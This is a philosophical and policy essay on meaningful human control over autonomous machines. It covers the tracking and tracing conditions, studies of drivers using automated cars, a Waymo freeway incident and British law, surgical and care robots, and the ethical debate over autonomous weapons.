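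A man who decides by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, even though the coin is outside his head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly treat a robot as part of the process by which people decide and act. They adapt the responsiveness condition into one they call tracking, and the ownership condition into one they call tracing.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make "responds" more precise with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows that something is true if

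1. it is true,
2. she believes it,
3. if it were false, she would not believe it, and
4. if it were true, she would believe it.

Suppose a woman is watching the Wimbledon final, with Federer close to beating Nadal. While she is making coffee, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final between the same players. She comes back, sees Federer at match point, and switches off, sure that he is this year's champion. Play resumes later and he wins. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but she does not know it, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

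A machine can be right by luck in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky standing in snow as a wolf. Finding this fault would take a pair of photographs that differed only in the background, since a high score on ordinary photographs could not reveal it.

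For a weapon, the same test applies to facts such as whether children are near the target. The weapon would have to detect children if they were there and register their absence if they weren't. It must also respond to people's reasons, so if the commander's reasons changed in a way that mattered morally, its behaviour would have to change too. No real sensor is right every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

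The relevant people don't have to include the operator. A driverless car should respond to the traffic laws that legislators wrote, and perhaps to some unwritten customs of the road, but not to a passenger's own interpretation of a red light. Designers can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. For example, a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could meet it on a road where barriers keep cyclists out.

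### Tracing

Philosophers already used the idea of tracing for cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

With machines, the earlier choice may belong to someone else entirely. A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it

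- understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, or is in a position to, and
- understands, or is in a position to, that other people may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

The same person has to both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse the weapon, and between them they have the necessary understanding, but it is still not under meaningful human control.

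Users have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot, for example, should find out how to overrule the aircraft's collision-avoidance system before taking off. Pilots cannot inspect everything themselves, so designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If a pilot checks properly and the system still leaves her in a bad situation she cannot get out of, the designers may be responsible.

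### One robot, two ways to fail

A robot carries hot soup to residents of a care home. The manager wants the soup to arrive warm, but not if anyone gets hurt. The robot can meet either condition while failing the other.

| Tracking | Tracing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | The robot slows down for unsteady residents. The manager has watched the tests, knows that it slips on wet floors, keeps it in after mopping, and accepts that she answers for it |
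| Fails | Met | The robot cannot detect people on the floor. The manager knows this and knows she would have to answer for an injury, but takes a chance. It runs over a fallen man's hand |
| Met | Fails | The robot responds well to everyone it meets. The maker's engineers know about the wet floors but think safety is the home's business. The manager accepts responsibility but thinks the robot never slips |

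When only tracking fails, the victim knows whom to complain to, but the robot has not responded to him or to the manager's wish to keep him safe. When only tracing fails, lunch may arrive safely for months, but the people who know about the wet floors don't feel obliged to act, and the manager doesn't know that she should. Tracing is therefore useful before an accident as well as afterwards, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want it to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

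The tracing condition is demanding in war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous drone: how powerful and accurate its weapons are, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether anyone could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. A rule that makes the general responsible for all this does not ensure that the general understands it.

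### Near and distant reasons

People usually have many reasons for one action, and a machine may respond to some of them but not others. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) give the example of a driver who steers right to leave the motorway, because she plans to go home and be well rested for work. They arrange such reasons on a scale from near to distant. Near reasons, such as the intention to steer right, are simple and usually close in time to the movement. Distant reasons, such as plans, laws and values, are broader and affect the movement only through nearer ones. Near reasons typically belong to the driver, while distant ones may belong to a government or a whole society.

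The scale helps to explain a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry. The car responded perfectly to the driver's near reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. It did not respond to his more distant plan to arrive safely, because its sensors failed to recognise the lorry and it did not slow down and pull over when he ignored several warnings to take the wheel. Tracing was doubtful too, because he may have had no proper training, and the name "Autopilot" may have led him to overestimate the car.

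Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control. If the Tesla had detected that its driver was not responding and stopped by itself, it would have served his plan better than it did by waiting for him.

They offer a simple rule as an illustration. The car should follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In one of their stories, Lucy is driving home manually in thick fog and is about to hit a wrecked car she cannot see. Her car steers around it, because her plan to get home safely overrides her intention to go straight on. In another, John reaches the same wreck, does not feel like helping, and tries to accelerate away. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest, because the legal duty to rescue is more distant than his plan to go home.

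Few people would say that John was in control of his car that night. The car followed society's reasons, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should follow. The rule also needs a way to rank distant reasons against each other. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a child breaks a traffic law but respects the value of human life, and both the law and that value are more distant reasons than her intention to swerve. A car that checked only the traffic law would stop her from swerving.

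### Good reasons, or merely the ones people have

Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and the commander is clearly to blame. In their view, meaningful control is necessary for acceptable conduct but does not guarantee it.

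The philosopher Veluwenkamp, whose argument Baum and colleagues discuss, thinks that a system must track normative reasons, not just motivating ones. A motivating reason is one that a person acts on, while a normative reason counts for or against an action whether or not anyone is moved by it. Suppose a driver heads for a bridge because it is on the shortest way home, unaware that it has collapsed. The shorter route is his motivating reason, but the collapse gives him a strong normative reason to stop. A car that tracked only his motivating reason would try to cross.

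The bridge example supports Veluwenkamp, but the unlawful attack is a harder case. If control requires good reasons, the commander's weapon was not under meaningful control, even though the commander used it exactly as intended. That conclusion sounds odd, and a guilty officer might try to use it as an excuse. A reviewer can avoid the confusion by reporting separately whether the machine does what its users want and whether what they want is acceptable.

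Another problem is that many normative reasons apply to everyone. If the maker, the manager and the nurse all have the same reason not to hurt a patient, we can't tell whose control a robot is under from the fact that it responds to that reason. Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles give them reasons of their own. For instance, a supervisor has particular duties to her own students, even if mentoring is good in general. Another solution is to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and tracking only to judge whether the machine behaves as it should.

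Sometimes the reasons do not settle what to do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that this is a problem for both tracking and tracing. For example, two residents of a care home fall at the same moment, and a robot has no better reason to help one than the other. It therefore cannot choose by responding to the balance of reasons, and nobody can justify its choice by citing a better reason. People could decide beforehand that it should pick at random in such cases, which would at least give them a policy to defend.

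### Other definitions of meaningful human control

Tracking and tracing were designed for machines of every kind. Writers on weapons have also proposed shorter lists.

In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, proposed three components of meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon must be properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained.

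In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini assign three roles to people. As Battaglia summarises them, a human must act as a failsafe, stepping in to prevent or limit harm from a malfunction. Someone must also be accountable if the weapon does wrong, and a human must be the moral agent who makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

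The same attack can meet one of these definitions but not another. Suppose an officer checks carefully that a desert area contains only enemy radars, then launches a well-tested loitering munition that she understands thoroughly. Ten minutes later its radio link fails, and the munition then chooses a radar and destroys it.

| Account | Likely verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled | The officer made an informed decision with a tested weapon |
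| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Controlled, if the munition still responds to the facts that matter | The officer understands it and accepts that she must answer for it |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Probably not controlled | Nobody could step in after the link failed |
| Article 36 | Controlled for one attack | Attacking another radar would need a new human judgement |

Amoroso and Tamburrini's moral-agent role also sets a stricter condition than tracking. A machine could respond faultlessly to every relevant human reason and still decide which person to kill. Someone who objects to a machine making that decision will find tracking and tracing insufficient.

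### Is the concept too vague?

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the United States has criticised meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous, and that no definition is universally accepted. Devitt calls the word "meaningful" subjective, complex, pluralistic and ambiguous, and notes that some people prefer to ask for just "control". She suggests thinking in terms of command, which makes people responsible for how they deploy a technology without requiring them to control it constantly.

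A supporter of meaningful human control can answer that law uses many words as vague as "meaningful". Armies must apply the proportionality rule, although nobody can replace its word "excessive" with a number. The tracking and tracing conditions are also more definite than the phrase "meaningful human control". But they contain the words "relevant" and "sufficient", and someone has to decide what these mean for each machine. The claim that a robot tracks human reasons is as vague as the claim that it is under human control. A reviewer could test a more specific claim, such as that the robot stops for a resident on the floor in at least 999 trials out of 1,000, because the home puts residents' safety before punctual meals.

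"Meaningful human control" has many rival meanings, and this is a more serious problem than its vagueness. Liu and Xu see the variety as an advantage, since critics and supporters of autonomous machines can share one goal and argue about how to reach it. But people who agree on the phrase may agree on very little. Two governments could sign the same promise of meaningful human control, one believing that an operator must approve every attack and the other that careful planning is enough. A company or government that claims to have such control should therefore have to state which definition it is using.

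### Control with nobody watching

Many people find it absurd to say that a machine is under human control when no human is paying attention to it. The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro argue that a human must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda disagrees, arguing that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow a proper procedure for planning attacks, such as NATO's, because they will then use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, they are clearly to blame.

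Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance in space and time. They think he is too optimistic about existing procedures, which require commanders to understand autonomous weapons but do not ensure that commanders understand them. They also accept the critics' view that the robots of 2018 could not track the reasons that the law of war requires on a changing battlefield, so a robot that started attacks there without supervision would not be under meaningful control.

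The dispute over whether human control is meaningful depends largely on how much can change after the last human decision. A care home can let a robot vacuum an empty, locked room overnight with no worrying loss of control. While a weapon searches a town for six hours, people will move, surrender and get hurt. The commander's reasons for attacking may no longer hold, and the weapon will continue anyway unless it can detect this or someone is watching.

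### Agents that plan for themselves

Tracking is harder when a machine breaks a general goal into many small steps of its own, because each step may be reasonable even though the overall pattern is not. In an example from Baum and colleagues, a research leader's software agent declines meetings when her diary is full. Each refusal has a good explanation, but students tend to ask at short notice, so after a week most of the people the agent has turned away are students. The agent responded to the leader's immediate reasons for declining meetings but not to a more distant reason, that she cares a great deal about supervising her students.

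A human secretary would probably have picked up this priority from working in the department, or could have asked. Baum and colleagues think that an AI agent cannot reliably learn distant reasons in either way, so people must write them down in advance, in what they call a normative agenda of rules, values and conditions for consulting a human. This agenda cannot be complete, because people often discover what they care about only when they see it neglected. The leader would therefore check the pattern of refusals, add a line about students, and check again.

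She would also be answerable for harm within her role even if she had done nothing wrong, which Baum and colleagues call strict answerability. She would owe the people affected an explanation, but would not necessarily deserve blame. She might show that the agent's action was justified, or admit that it was wrong but explain why she could not have known.

The philosopher Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that the person did have an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. Their reply at least partly answers Matthias. The owner of the galloping robot pet could not have foreseen the gallop, but could have thought about collisions with children before switching it on. The reply does not show that anyone deserves punishment, so Sparrow's problem remains for people who think a war crime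 requires a culprit.

The maker may be answerable as well. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures by the user, who may write a poor agenda or neglect to inspect the results, from failures of the technology, which may be unable to represent the agenda properly or make the agent follow it. Several people can be fully answerable for the same harm, since one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. On this view, there is usually someone to ask, and the difficulty is deciding whom to ask first.

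A company could write an impressive agenda and schedule regular inspections without changing anything its agents do. Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal can't prevent such empty compliance, but they think it makes it easier to recognise. A reviewer could change one line of the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Baum and colleagues say people should postpone using an agent for high-risk work if no available technology can make it follow its agenda.

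Baum and colleagues' account covers one person in charge of one or more agents. They leave open how to divide responsibility among several people who give instructions to the same robot, as a nurse, a ward manager and a patient's family might in a hospital.

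## Checking human control over cars and other civilian robots

An engineer cannot test whether a car tracks "the relevant moral reasons" until someone specifies which reasons matter and when. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that bring tracking and tracing closer to design requirements. They think a system that completely lacks any one of them is not under meaningful human control. A system with all four might still fall short, and how much of each is enough depends on the machine and its setting.

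### Four properties of a controllable system

The first property is a moral operational design domain, which covers what a machine ought to do as well as the usual limits on where and when it can work. A hammer can injure someone as easily as it can drive in a nail, but its users know which use is acceptable. Acceptable use is less obvious with a driverless car. The car might be able to creep past paramedics treating someone in the road without touching anyone, even though it should not be there.

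Designers can find such cases through interviews and workshops with the people affected. They can then enforce some of the limits with geofencing, which keeps a machine inside a boundary on a digital map, or with envelope protection, which stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft outside its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and nobody can measure them directly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people to still be able to decide when a system should depart from its limits, and whether to use it at all.

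People and machines also need compatible models of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is doing what. A dangerous mismatch occurs when the driver believes the car is steering but the car's software records the driver as steering. An engineer could check for this mismatch by pausing a simulated drive, asking the driver who is in control, and comparing the answer with the software's record. Designers must also decide how detailed the machine's model should be. The car may need only a pedestrian's position and path, or it may also need to estimate her age and intentions.

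The third property matches responsibility to what people can do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take the rule from Flemisch and colleagues, who study how people and machines share control. It amounts to

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should be held responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. A driver who is allowed to brake at any time, but is first warned a fraction of a second before impact, has the authority to brake but not the ability to do so in time. Drivers can also lose skill if they rarely drive.

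Finally, the machine's actions should be explicitly linked to human decisions. Anyone whose decision has moral consequences for the machine's behaviour should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After an accident, an investigator should be able to trace it to the decisions that led to it. This is stricter than the original tracing condition, which requires only that a suitable person exists, even if nobody can find them. It requires records of decisions about design, policy and use, which are difficult to keep when hundreds of people and many separate components contribute to one outcome.

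### People further from the machine

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) maps everyone who can influence a machine. The machine and its user are in the middle, with any remote supervisor close by. Designers, manufacturers and trainers are further out, followed by regulators and society. A reviewer identifies what each group can control and how it could improve the system. For example, a user may learn from experience, a manufacturer can issue a software update, and a regulator can change the rules.

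The map adds correction over time to the four properties. A car under good control when it went on sale may not stay that way if nobody can fix the faults that appear later. Calvert also adds redundancy, a backup for when the machine or its user fails, which the original theory did not include. The framework helps less with tracking, because someone still has to define the relevant human reasons for each machine and check that it responds to them.

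### Asking drivers whether they are in control

One way to measure control is to ask the people who are supposed to have it. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, which a driver must supervise constantly. They searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane close to a word such as "safe" or "trust", then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The table adds up their counts for the four tasks.

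| What the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers said they felt unsafe, they described a car that had not done what they wanted. Feeling safe was weaker evidence of tracking. One driver felt safe because they could quickly override sudden braking with a foot on the accelerator, and another because the car seemed to be the better driver. The connection between feelings and tracking is probably weaker than the figures suggest, because the researchers often had to judge both from the same remark.

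*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared what drivers felt with what they did. In a virtual-reality simulator, 24 people repeatedly drove 1.4 kilometres along a country road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour, overtaking slower traffic. The car steered itself along a recorded path. Once in every automated drive, that path led towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

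Each person drove four times with shared steering, in which the driver and the car both turned the wheel, and four times with traded steering, in which the car stopped steering when the driver applied enough force. After each drive, they rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five statements, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle", were based on the properties other than the moral operational design domain, and the other two covered safety and trust.

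With shared steering, drivers reacted faster to the failure and had more time to spare before a collision. But their ratings were mostly unrelated to their behaviour. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between the two and confirmed only one. Drivers felt the car understood them less when they and the car pushed the wheel in opposite directions, and this result holds after correcting for the 15 tests. Contrary to another prediction, slower reactions went with a greater feeling of control, perhaps because a late reaction needs a bigger turn of the wheel, which feels more like being in charge. This result is weaker, however, and could be due to chance.

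The car in this experiment followed the same kind of fixed path whatever the driver intended, so it could not understand drivers' intentions. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood just by softening the steering. George and colleagues present their findings as preliminary because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. Even so, a reviewer should not accept drivers' satisfaction as proof that they have control.

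Their method follows Verhagen and colleagues' work on firefighting robots, which also combined people's reports with records of their interactions with the robots. Verhagen and colleagues measured situational awareness too, or how well a person knows what is going on. This is useful because a firefighter could feel fully in control of a robot while unaware that it had driven past a second victim.

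### Assessing a driverless taxi

A driverless taxi has no driver to interview, so a reviewer has to look at what the car does and who is responsible for it. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, three cars run by Waymo, the largest American operator, entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its city services running. It said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

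The taxi should respond to the reasons of several groups of people, most of whom are outside it.

| Whose reason | What they want | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | To arrive safely | Tracked on city streets, judging by crash rates |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Not to be hit | Tracked on city streets, judging by crash rates |
| Road workers | To keep traffic out of the place where they are working | Not tracked on at least one freeway |
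| Highway patrol officers | To hold traffic back | Not tracked in at least one case |

Both failures concerned institutional facts, namely that someone with authority had closed part of the road or was holding back traffic. A car that responds well to objects in its path can still miss such facts. The public accounts do not make clear whether the cars failed to detect the cones and patrol cars or detected them and chose badly. Waymo's engineers would need to know which, because better cameras would fix only the first fault. A reviewer could test the repair by sending a car towards the same stretch of road with and without a closure, and varying how workers mark the closure.

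The moral operating domain also failed. Waymo presumably did not want its cars to enter active construction zones, but such a limit is useful only if the car can tell when it is about to enter one.

Passengers cannot satisfy the tracing condition, because they have no authority over the driving and know little about the software. Remote staff are better candidates. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that the cars depend on "a lot of human components behind the scenes", and remote staff have some ability to help a car that has stopped and requested help. But a car that has not recognised a closure as a problem may not request help, and at freeway speed it could be inside the closure before a remote worker understood the scene. Remote staff therefore have almost no ability to keep a moving car out of a closure, and making them responsible for doing so would break the rule that responsibility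 must not exceed ability.

The strongest candidate for meeting the tracing condition is whoever approved the return to freeways. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, a nationwide pause and corrective changes. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, and by then its managers could have known about the danger. The condition is met if at least one of them understood how well the changes worked and accepted that she would have to answer for them. Sataua's report names no such person, so an outsider can trace the incidents to the company but not to a human being. A reviewer with access to Waymo's records could ask who signed the approval, which test results they had seen, and which remaining faults they knew about.

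Control from further away did work, though slowly. The regulator stopped the freeway service six days after the Burlingame incident, and Waymo extended the pause to other states. But the regulator found that cars had kept entering construction zones after the changes made in response to the May incidents, so the first correction had failed. On this evidence, Waymo's freeway driving was not under meaningful human control at construction closures. Its city driving needs to be judged separately, with tests of how the cars handle closures and police instructions at lower speeds.

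### Whether a safer record can replace human control

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. The estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77. Waymo's cars were therefore in 82% fewer injury crashes, about 182 compared with an estimated 1,023 for human drivers. They were in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death.

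Independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion from older data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After excluding incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police, the researchers found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They could not make this comparison for other companies, which do not publish how far their cars drive.

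These results are a strong argument against requiring a human at the wheel. If Waymo's estimate is right, average human drivers would have been involved in about 840 more injury crashes over the same distance. Reimer thinks driverless cars must become "magnitudes safer" than people before their use expands. Waymo's injury-crash rate is already five to six times lower than that of human drivers, and delaying expansion until it is ten times lower would leave more people in cars that crash more often.

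However, the record leaves out much of what went wrong in November. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers excludes freeways, so it cannot show that the cars are safer there. It also counts crashes, and the freeway incidents caused none, so a fleet could repeatedly drive through road closures without worsening its record as long as it did not crash.

A good record can also go out of date. Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles belong to earlier versions. If a new version drives m million miles without a serious-injury crash, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/m per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, so the new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one before they could conclude from this record alone that it was safer than people. Engineers can use simulations and earlier results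 to reach a judgement sooner, but someone has to make that judgement and take responsibility for it.

Unlike one driver's inattention, a software flaw may cause every car with that software to make the same mistake, as when three cars entered a construction site near Burlingame. People therefore need to be able to stop or correct the whole fleet quickly.

A safer record can therefore justify removing the driver, and even removing a remote worker's power to override the car if overrides cause more harm than they prevent. But people are still needed to decide where the cars may go, investigate incidents that hurt nobody, and explain themselves to those who are hurt. Waymo exercised this kind of control when it paused freeway driving.

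### A law that names the responsible company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifies in advance who is accountable for a self-driving vehicle. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety standard must be at least that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver used in Waymo's comparison.

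Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its maker or software developer, which is responsible for keeping it up to the standard. If someone in the car could drive, the Act calls that person the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how it drives, but must take over if the car issues a timely request. A taxi without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, whose duties include detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

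This follows the rule on responsibility and ability quite closely. If the car runs a red light while a passenger reads a newspaper, the company that can change the software is responsible, not the passenger. The company also commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer generally pays the victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

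If the Burlingame incident had happened in Britain under this Act, it would have been clear which companies to question. But the Act does not guarantee meaningful human control, because a company can hold a licence even if no single person there both understands the software and accepts responsibility for it. Regulators would have to check for such a person when they approve the company.

### Surgical and care robots

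Tracing is easier with most surgical robots, because they copy the movements of a surgeon who can override them at any moment. Calvert reports a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 1, the robot can constrain or correct the surgeon's movements. At level 2, it carries out tasks that the surgeon assigns, and at level 3 it also works out how to do them. At level 4, it performs a whole operation under supervision, and at level 5 it works without supervision.

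The surgeon's ability needs the closest checking at levels 3 and 4. She keeps full authority to take over, but if the robot does nearly all the routine operations, she gets less practice and may need to take over only when something has gone badly wrong. A hospital could have surgeons perform a set number of operations by hand each year, and could test them on sudden failures in a simulator. The surgeon also needs to know what the robot is about to do, since she cannot prevent a cut she learns about only when it happens.

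Care robots work more slowly, but the people around them are less likely to have had any training. Suppose a robot lifts an old woman out of bed every morning in her own home. It is strong enough to lift her against her will, so its moral operating domain should exclude doing so. She may think it will stop if she says "wait", when it responds only to "stop". An engineer can find that mismatch by watching her use the robot, and fix it by making the robot respond to "wait" too.

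Matching responsibility to ability is harder. The care company may name as the robot's supervisor a night worker who looks after several homes and cannot safely lower the woman from a distance. The company should then send someone to the house or enable the robot to set the woman down by itself. The woman's daughter may also have changed the time of the lift through an app without realising that her mother takes a sedative late at night. If the robot records who changed the schedule, an investigator can trace the change to the daughter. A warning about the sedative when she makes the change would let her reconsider before anyone falls.

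## Deciding whether a machine may be given the decision to kill

A driverless taxi may kill someone even though its makers design it not to, whereas a weapon that targets people is working properly when it kills them. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, the lawyer Christof Heyns (2017) draws this contrast and asks whether such weapons can pick targets at least as well as people do and, if they can, whether anyone should let them. Someone who answers no to the second question would reject these weapons however few errors they made.

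### The humane robot

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist behind the ethical governor, thinks that refusing to use autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts with how badly soldiers behave. In a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on troops deployed in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

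A robot would not feel anger or need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot at once because waiting could kill him, whereas a robot could wait and risk only hardware. A robot also need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a probable factor in the *Vincennes* shootdown. He expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources, faster. Robots could also report crimes by the soldiers around them, who might behave better as a result.

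Arkin concludes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if robots came to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, there might be a moral imperative to use them. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities should use precision-guided bombs. But he thinks robots will reach this standard "not soon and not easily", wants them to work alongside soldiers in narrow kinds of mission, and supports a moratorium until they meet international standards.

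Even opponents accept part of this case. Heyns pointed out in his 2013 report to the United Nations that robots do not rape, and would not torture civilians unless someone programmed them to.

However, feelings also restrain soldiers. Arkin himself cites a study, which historians have since disputed, of American troops in the Second World War. Only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at the enemy, although 80% had the chance. A robot would have no such reluctance. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons make killing more routine and so weaken the moral restraint of the people who use them.

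Arkin compares the robot with a frightened soldier, but another alternative is a pilot who flies an armed drone from another continent. She is in no danger, and software that recognises civilians could warn her before she fires. Arkin replies that remote crews commit abuses too, and that distance can make killing feel unreal. Even so, he needs to compare a robot acting alone with a remote operator who has the same software. The robot's clearest advantages over the operator are speed and the ability to keep working without a radio link.

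### The error rates Arkin's case needs

To support Arkin's claim, someone would have to compare robots and people on the same kind of mission, with the same information, and count how often each attacked someone the law protects. Because a weapon that never fires would never attack a protected person, they would also have to count the lawful targets each failed to attack.

Arkin's two papers show that soldiers' conduct leaves plenty of room for improvement, but not that a machine would do better. The survey of soldiers covers attitudes and admitted misconduct, including kicks and broken property, so it gives no rate of unlawful killings per attack to compare with a machine's. His group had tested its prototype only in simulation.

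Waymo could compare its taxis with human drivers because both cover many miles on the same streets and their crashes are recorded. War provides much less data. By the statistical rule that also applies to new versions of Waymo's software, showing that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks are unlawful would take about 3,000 attacks with none unlawful. After each attack, someone would have to establish who had died and what they had been doing. Meanwhile, the enemy would be learning how to fool the weapon.

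Robots could have a lower error rate than soldiers and still cause more deaths. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks, of which 10% are unlawful. Robots make attacking so easy that their owner orders 300 attacks, of which 5% are unlawful. The soldiers carry out 10 unlawful attacks and the robots 15. The 2013 United Nations report warned of this effect.

Sparrow disputes the standard as well as the evidence. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow points out that troops who deliberately or negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse themselves by saying that other troops kill three. On this view, people owe civilians perfect compliance, even if they seldom achieve it. This is right for deliberate and negligent killing, but nobody expects soldiers never to make an honest mistake. If a robot's remaining errors were honest mistakes, and its users had done everything feasible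 to prevent them, it would be hard to justify using soldiers who would kill more civilians.

### Impartial enforcement

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate its enforcement as far as possible, including in war. The rule of law is supposed to let people live under principles that apply impartially to everyone, but the people who enforce it are biased, get tired and give in to temptation. MacIntosh argues that engineers could build machines without these faults, working without time pressure while colleagues and interest groups check the work for bias.

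MacIntosh imagines a country that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use weapons it gave them to take revenge on a rival religious group. Autonomous weapons that the country programmed itself might win the war without the revenge. The example is good, but it assumes that the country is impartial.

The argument also depends on what law is. MacIntosh distinguishes a "rote" conception, in which law consists of clear rules to be applied literally, from a "deliberation" conception, in which people argue about what ambiguous rules mean and whether they fit the case. Under the second conception, machines could take over only the parts of law that come close to clear rules, such as parking enforcement. The rule against excessive civilian harm is not that clear. MacIntosh adds that knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it.

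### The dignity of the person killed

Heyns objects to the consistency that MacIntosh admires. He argues that enemy fighters whom an army may lawfully kill lose their protection from attack but keep their right to dignity, which includes being taken seriously as separate and irreplaceable individuals. People who program or activate an autonomous weapon decide to kill "in advance, in the abstract", before they can know the circumstances of the person who will die.

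Heyns compares giving a machine the decision to kill with a mandatory death penalty, which judges must impose on everyone who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers think such laws violate the right to life because they prevent the judge from considering whether a lesser punishment would be enough. Heyns also adopts Asaro's argument that the law of war implicitly requires a deliberate human decision to kill. On this view, people have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they cannot pass that authority to a machine.

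The death-penalty comparison is weaker than it looks, because a convicted prisoner is helpless and the court has time to think. The law of war lets soldiers attack enemy fighters for belonging to the enemy's forces, without considering what each one deserves.

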